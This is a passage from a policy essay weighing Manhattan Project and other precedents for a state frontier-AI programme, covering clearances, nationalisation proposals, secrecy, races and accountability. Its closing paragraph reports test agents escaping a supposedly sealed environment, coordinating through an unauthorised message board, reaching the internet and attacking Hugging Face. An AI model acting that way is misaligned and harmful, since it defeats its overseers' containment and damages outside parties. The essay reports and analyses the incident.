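They would also bring their vetting procedures. A background check can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Many may now be American citizens, but relatives or property abroad can still complicate an investigation, and non-citizens normally can't get a clearance. Rejected researchers could take their skills to a competitor, perhaps in China. Others might refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join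 a start-up instead.

Nevo replies that most of the work in an AI laboratory doesn't require read access to the full weights of a frontier model, so only small groups would need to work in isolation. This makes the burden much more bearable, if a company can separate those groups from everyone else. Researchers elsewhere in the building would still know valuable methods, even if they couldn't copy the model.

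Clearances also provide limited protection for their cost. Edward Snowden had one when he copied the NSA's files. Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, helped introduce continuous monitoring of staff and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. An AI company could adopt both measures without waiting for its staff to be cleared, and the government could warn it about spies and test its defences. The state's expertise is therefore a good reason to cooperate closely, but a weaker reason to move the whole workforce into government service.

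Isolation no longer fully protects a model once customers can use it. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, and Nevo knows of no reliable defence. A project could avoid this by keeping its best model offline, but it would give up most of the model's commercial value.

### The argument over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for the state to take full ownership of the companies. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy rich men, and points to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and kept working on it. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic, which he says would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in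 damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission to cause smaller harms, but it would determine when one regulator could step in, and other laws would still apply below it.

In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) rejects any payment to the owners. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, in which the public has to prevail over the companies, and proposes using the Defense Production Act.

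If AI is as dangerous as some of its makers say, its private owners have a weak claim to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Even the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided compensation for the owners of fissile material. Buying Anthropic at its November share price would cost about $1.4 trillion. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state, and nationalisation would give that state their models.

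*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the companies once they fail. It argues that they could fail because a new model is expensive, loses its value within months and has free competitors that are nearly as good. The government would then run research in something like a national laboratory, and local or regional utilities would operate the data centres. The government would not rescue executives or investors, and it would pay researchers civil-service salaries. The public would get open models that carry no advertising and that Congress could oversee. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that any bailout should bring public ownership, unlike the rescues after the 2008 financial crisis.

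Anthropic's share sale, three months after their essay appeared in August, makes the condition look more distant than it did then. Anthropic's huge commitments to its suppliers could still bring it about. A bankrupt company would be cheaper to acquire, and its owners would have less to defend in court. But if it failed because free models were almost as good, the public would have less need to own it. Civil-service pay would also make it hard to keep the researchers, who are much of what the government would want.

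Senator Bernie Sanders proposes instead that the government take a share of ownership in AI companies. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes Sanders's bill as a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. The CIA concealed its ownership of Crypto AG for much the same reason.

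In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition reveals what works because many firms try different ideas, whereas a government with a stake would start choosing which firms and technical methods to support. He also fears for free speech. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

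Parts of the administration agree with him. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answered "I hope not" when an interviewer asked about government ownership, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. But the administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in Intel.

Thierer is right that officials can choose badly, as they did with the Future Imagery Architecture satellites. But state programmes have sometimes preserved competition. Groves paid for several ways of making bomb material, and companies were free to compete to sell GPS receivers even though the government owned the satellites. His argument is strongest against a single project that absorbs every laboratory, and weaker against a public model that competes with private ones.

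In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) expect companies that give the government shares to get more back through favourable policies, because the government would want to protect its investment. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the energy that AI companies use and build public models alongside the companies' own.

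## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

Each plan for a state AI programme copies something that worked before, such as Groves's single command or Bissell's small office. The copy will fail if AI lacks the conditions that made the original work. The precedent is useless for that purpose if no government could create those conditions, but if one could, the argument is about whether they are worth what it would have to spend or give up.

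### No equivalent of the first atomic test

The Manhattan Project's central problem was hard but clear. Its engineers had to bring enough fissile material together quickly enough for it to explode, and when the test bomb went off in New Mexico in July 1945, they knew they had succeeded. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina point out that AI researchers have no such test for AGI and don't agree on how they would recognise it. Scientists who study animals have similar trouble deciding what counts as general intelligence.

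A government could have a clear test of success if it chose a narrower goal, such as a system that recognises faces better than any person. But it would then need a separate project for every task, and none of them would justify the comparison with the atomic bomb.

Martin and Halina also argued that a crash programme in AI would be a riskier investment, because physicists had done the hard science before 1942, whereas nobody yet understood the principles of intelligence. Progress since then has weakened this objection. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Developers made that progress without an agreed theory of intelligence. Martin and Halina's doubts about money have held up even less well. They found no AI initiative anywhere near the bomb's cost, which they put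 at $30 billion in modern money. Four companies planned to invest about 24 times that sum in 2026, much of it in AI.

The point about the finishing line still holds, because no index score can establish that a project's work is done. Groves could judge nearly every decision by whether it would produce a bomb sooner. The managers of an AGI project would have to argue about what they were building as well as how to build it. Officials could set their own target, such as Laye's proposed ten years of research in one year, but a contractor might meet it without producing what the government wanted.

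Frontier AI's lack of a clear end point weakens the comparison with the other precedents much less than the comparison with the wartime bomb project. The NSA's work has never had an end point either, because foreign governments keep changing their codes. Even the nuclear programme continued for decades after 1945, and most of the money was spent on aircraft, missiles and other systems rather than explosives. The lack of an end point therefore rules out a three-year crash programme modelled on the bomb, but not a permanent agency that buys, tests or builds AI.

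### A product as well as a weapon

The first atomic bombs had one lawful user and one purpose. Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which grew piece by piece while people argued over what form it should take and who should control it. Private companies started the grid, and regulators had to intervene before it could work on a large scale.

Electricity also counts against the claim that governments always take over technologies that decide wars. Every tank and missile factory needs it, yet the United States never put the whole industry under military command. It didn't need to, because it could leave power stations and steelworks in private hands and keep secret only the last steps, in which engineers turn ordinary inputs into a bomber. If AI is a general input of this kind, the armed forces could buy the same models as everyone else and add their own secret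 data and tools.

There was good evidence for this view in 2024. Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming tasks by itself, but 14 to 23 per cent with scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a model work through a problem in steps. Much of a model's usefulness therefore came from what the user added.

The case is weaker now that some models are dangerous with little added to them. In April 2026 Anthropic said its model Mythos could hack well enough to disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces depend on. The company withheld it from general sale and gave access to partners such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so they could repair their systems. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that such models are both weapons and the next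 big thing in business software. Ball adds that the United States can't win an AI race unless businesses throughout the economy use the technology.

One part of the nuclear precedent, the legal monopoly Congress created in 1946, does not transfer to frontier AI. Congress could reserve fissile material for the state with little immediate economic loss because hardly anyone outside the government was using it. A similar law for frontier models would remove most of their economic value along with the danger.

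GPS engineers designed separate military and civilian signals, so the military could keep the precise one for itself and give civilians a simpler one. An AI model finds software flaws equally well whether its user wants to repair or exploit them, so its developer can't simply remove the military capability and release the rest. The developer can choose its customers, as Anthropic did, but this becomes harder to sustain once a competitor sells a similar model to everyone.

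### From owner to customer

In the older programmes, the government usually acted before private companies did. Private reactors, commercial satellite images and GPS receivers all appeared after the state had developed the underlying technology or opened the market. In frontier AI, companies developed the technology first, and the government is asking for access to their work.

*Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, a newspaper commentary by Zhang from December 2025, describes the government's change of role as a decline from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". His evidence is the order that created the Genesis Mission. It requires the energy secretary to arrange access to proprietary data and to identify computing resources that companies could supply. It also calls for rules on who will own the resulting inventions, whereas the government controlled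 the patents in the Manhattan Project. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears in the order six times.

The Energy Department owns the laboratories and supercomputers at the centre of the mission, and the laboratories' scientists can judge much of what companies offer. Zhang therefore goes too far when he says that Washington is buying services it doesn't control or even understand. But he is right that the government would be bargaining over data, computing and inventions that Groves could obtain by contract from firms with no other lawful customer.

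A takeover today would disrupt existing products and the plans of the investors who paid for them, and it might disperse the staff. According to Ball, as many as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories are foreign nationals, so security clearances would be a severe problem. The Manhattan Project also employed foreigners, including refugees who had fled the enemy and a team from Britain, which was an ally in the war. Many of today's researchers, however, come from China, the rival that an American project would be meant to beat.

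Martin and Halina describe how emigration from Europe in the 1930s and then the war brought almost all the most relevant experts into the Manhattan Project. AI researchers now work for competing companies that respond to commercial incentives. A government could offer enough money to attract some of them, but it would struggle to recreate the shared fear that made physicists accept life at Los Alamos.

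*Locked Down*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, argues that none of this will stop the state from absorbing AI. He says nation states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful technology in turn, from tanks and missiles to surveillance and supercomputers. He sees American officials starting to do the same with AI by limiting some models to trusted partners and moving control of policy from technology entrepreneurs to the intelligence agencies. He expects this to continue and wants to keep it from concentrating too much power.

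His history is convincing about missiles but less so about computers, which banks and universities soon bought for themselves.

The state can interrupt the companies' business. Government action in June took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). By October the administration had a framework for new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. Officials had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether a company could still share a model with foreign governments.

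Permanently seizing a company would be harder, as Truman found when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills. The power to switch off a product also doesn't let officials direct the research behind it. A state programme is therefore still possible, but the reversal of roles makes it slower, more expensive and probably dependent on new laws.

### How long a secret lasts

Companies sell access to their models, publish some of their methods and lose employees to one another. Some also release open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, threatens the Pentagon too, because its systems are based on publicly released models.

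In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Country | Released | Index score | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150.0 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 2025 | 153.5 | No |
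| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 148.2 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 2026 | 151.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | April 2026 | 159.4 | No |

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which covers almost the whole difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months.

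Even eight months is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the first American bomb. But the AI estimates compare publicly available models, so a state project that never released its best model could have a longer lead.

Ideas are harder to keep secret than models. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that even with security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Until a government knew this, it risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942 and again after Hiroshima, which proved that the investment would produce a bomb. An AI company reveals the same kind of secret whenever it demonstrates a new ability.

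Attempts to conceal information can reveal it. According to Ord, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing in journals. The American government later removed a sentence from its public report on the project because it mentioned reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down the first reactor at Hanford. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the omission.

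Secrecy can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the failed attempts to bring atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. They expect secrecy to be important, and perhaps harmful, in future cases. Hatz reports their view that it can hamper deliberation and undermine the trust governments need to cooperate. Secrecy was only one reason the American plan for international control failed, along with Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. But to reassure China, an AI project would have to disclose something to Chinese officials, and its security officers would have good reasons to refuse.

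A defender of the nuclear analogy can reply that ideas were never the main obstacle. A Los Alamos National Laboratory article on early plans for arms control quotes Wellerstein's remark that without raw uranium "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on industrial plant. Groves allowed a public report on the general methods, and *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who explains that Groves cared most about the most technical and advanced secrets. The closest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and practical experience of running tens of thousands of them.

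Chips are much easier to control than ideas, but developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Better methods, or answers collected from other companies' models, may explain the small gap. A bomb maker cannot make up for a shortage of uranium in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

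A long monopoly based on secret methods is unrealistic while companies sell frontier models. Good security could still protect one set of weights or preserve a lead of several months.

### Whether there is a race

Americans have twice accelerated a dangerous technology because they feared a rival's crash programme that did not exist. Supporters of a crash AI programme usually say that the United States must beat China.

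In the first case, the atomic bomb, Germany's leaders decided in June 1942 against a full programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Allies didn't know about the decision, partly because they hardly spied on the German programme until after the Normandy landings. Ord finds this puzzling, because the Americans and the British had started their own programmes largely from fear of Germany.

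Evidence that there was no German bomb to deter changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning this late in 1944, but no other scientist left the Manhattan Project for that reason.

The second case was the missile gap. In the late 1950s, Air Force and CIA estimates allowed for several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and perhaps as early as 1959. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that access to secret intelligence had misled him and his colleagues. Officials classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, so many of those who had believed in the gap could not learn that it was imaginary.

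These cases don't prove that races are always illusions. Some American experts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build its bomb. The physicists of 1939 were mistaken about Germany, but their fear was reasonable because chemists there had just discovered fission. Both mistakes show how valuable accurate information about a rival can be before a government commits to a crash programme.

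Washington has much better information about Chinese AI than it had about German physics. Chinese companies release models that anyone can test, and often release the weights as well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming and other multi-step tasks as the closed American models. China is a real competitor, and in that respect the German comparison fails.

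A good Chinese commercial model is not evidence that China has a state crash programme for AGI. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is gaining ground through talent and steady research funding. If so, a short American crash programme would be an odd response to a rival that is investing for decades.

Public releases could also conceal a secret effort, since a Chinese developer could withhold its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Intelligence agencies can look for large new data centres, unexplained government spending and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. These signs would be more useful than test scores for judging whether China had begun a sprint, though none would be conclusive.

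A sprint could be dangerous even against a real competitor. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched. In the model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The race premise therefore doesn't invalidate the analogy, but anyone who argues for haste on that basis has the burden of proof.

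### Who decides, and who profits

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares this to the power of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the president is elected and can be impeached by Congress, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies answer to investors, so Gibbons wants regulation that applies to all of them.

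The contrast is a little too favourable to the state, since only a small circle decided wartime policy on the bomb. The scientists lacked influence over how it was used, which Martin and Halina see as the one respect in which AI may well resemble the Manhattan Project.

An elected government may also be less cautious than a company. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on limits. Gibbons says the courts have found the supply-chain label unlawful. Since the administration began reviewing new models under its unpublished framework, company chiefs no longer make release decisions entirely alone.

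In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan, Tooze (2026) objects to the motives of those in charge of AI. He writes that its leading figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. Their calls for regulation therefore meet the same suspicion that Sacks voiced about Amodei's plan. Tooze traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, and notes that its developers first relied on technology companies' cash and now depend increasingly on Wall Street.

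Tooze concedes that private interests also shaped the nuclear arms race. Much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on it went to contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. But those contractors needed a government order before they could build a warhead, whereas AI companies can build without one and sell to anyone, so a conflict of interest affects the technology more directly. A law like the one Amodei proposes could reduce the problem without public ownership.

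Political support for such a law may be harder to find than it was in 1946. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, an account of a Foreign Affairs article, notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into action. Recent accidents with AI models have alarmed officials but seemed remote to most people.

Gibbons's comparison of safety shows a deeper difference in how tightly nuclear weapons and AI models are held. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control. AI companies do nearly the opposite with their models, because they make money by distributing them widely. A state project could keep its models in a guarded building, but it would still have to control what they did there.

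The nuclear programme offers useful experience in keeping thieves out, but almost none in containing a technology that can act on its own, and government ownership would not supply that experience. The enriched uranium at Oak Ridge could not look for weaknesses in the site's security, but AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their task.
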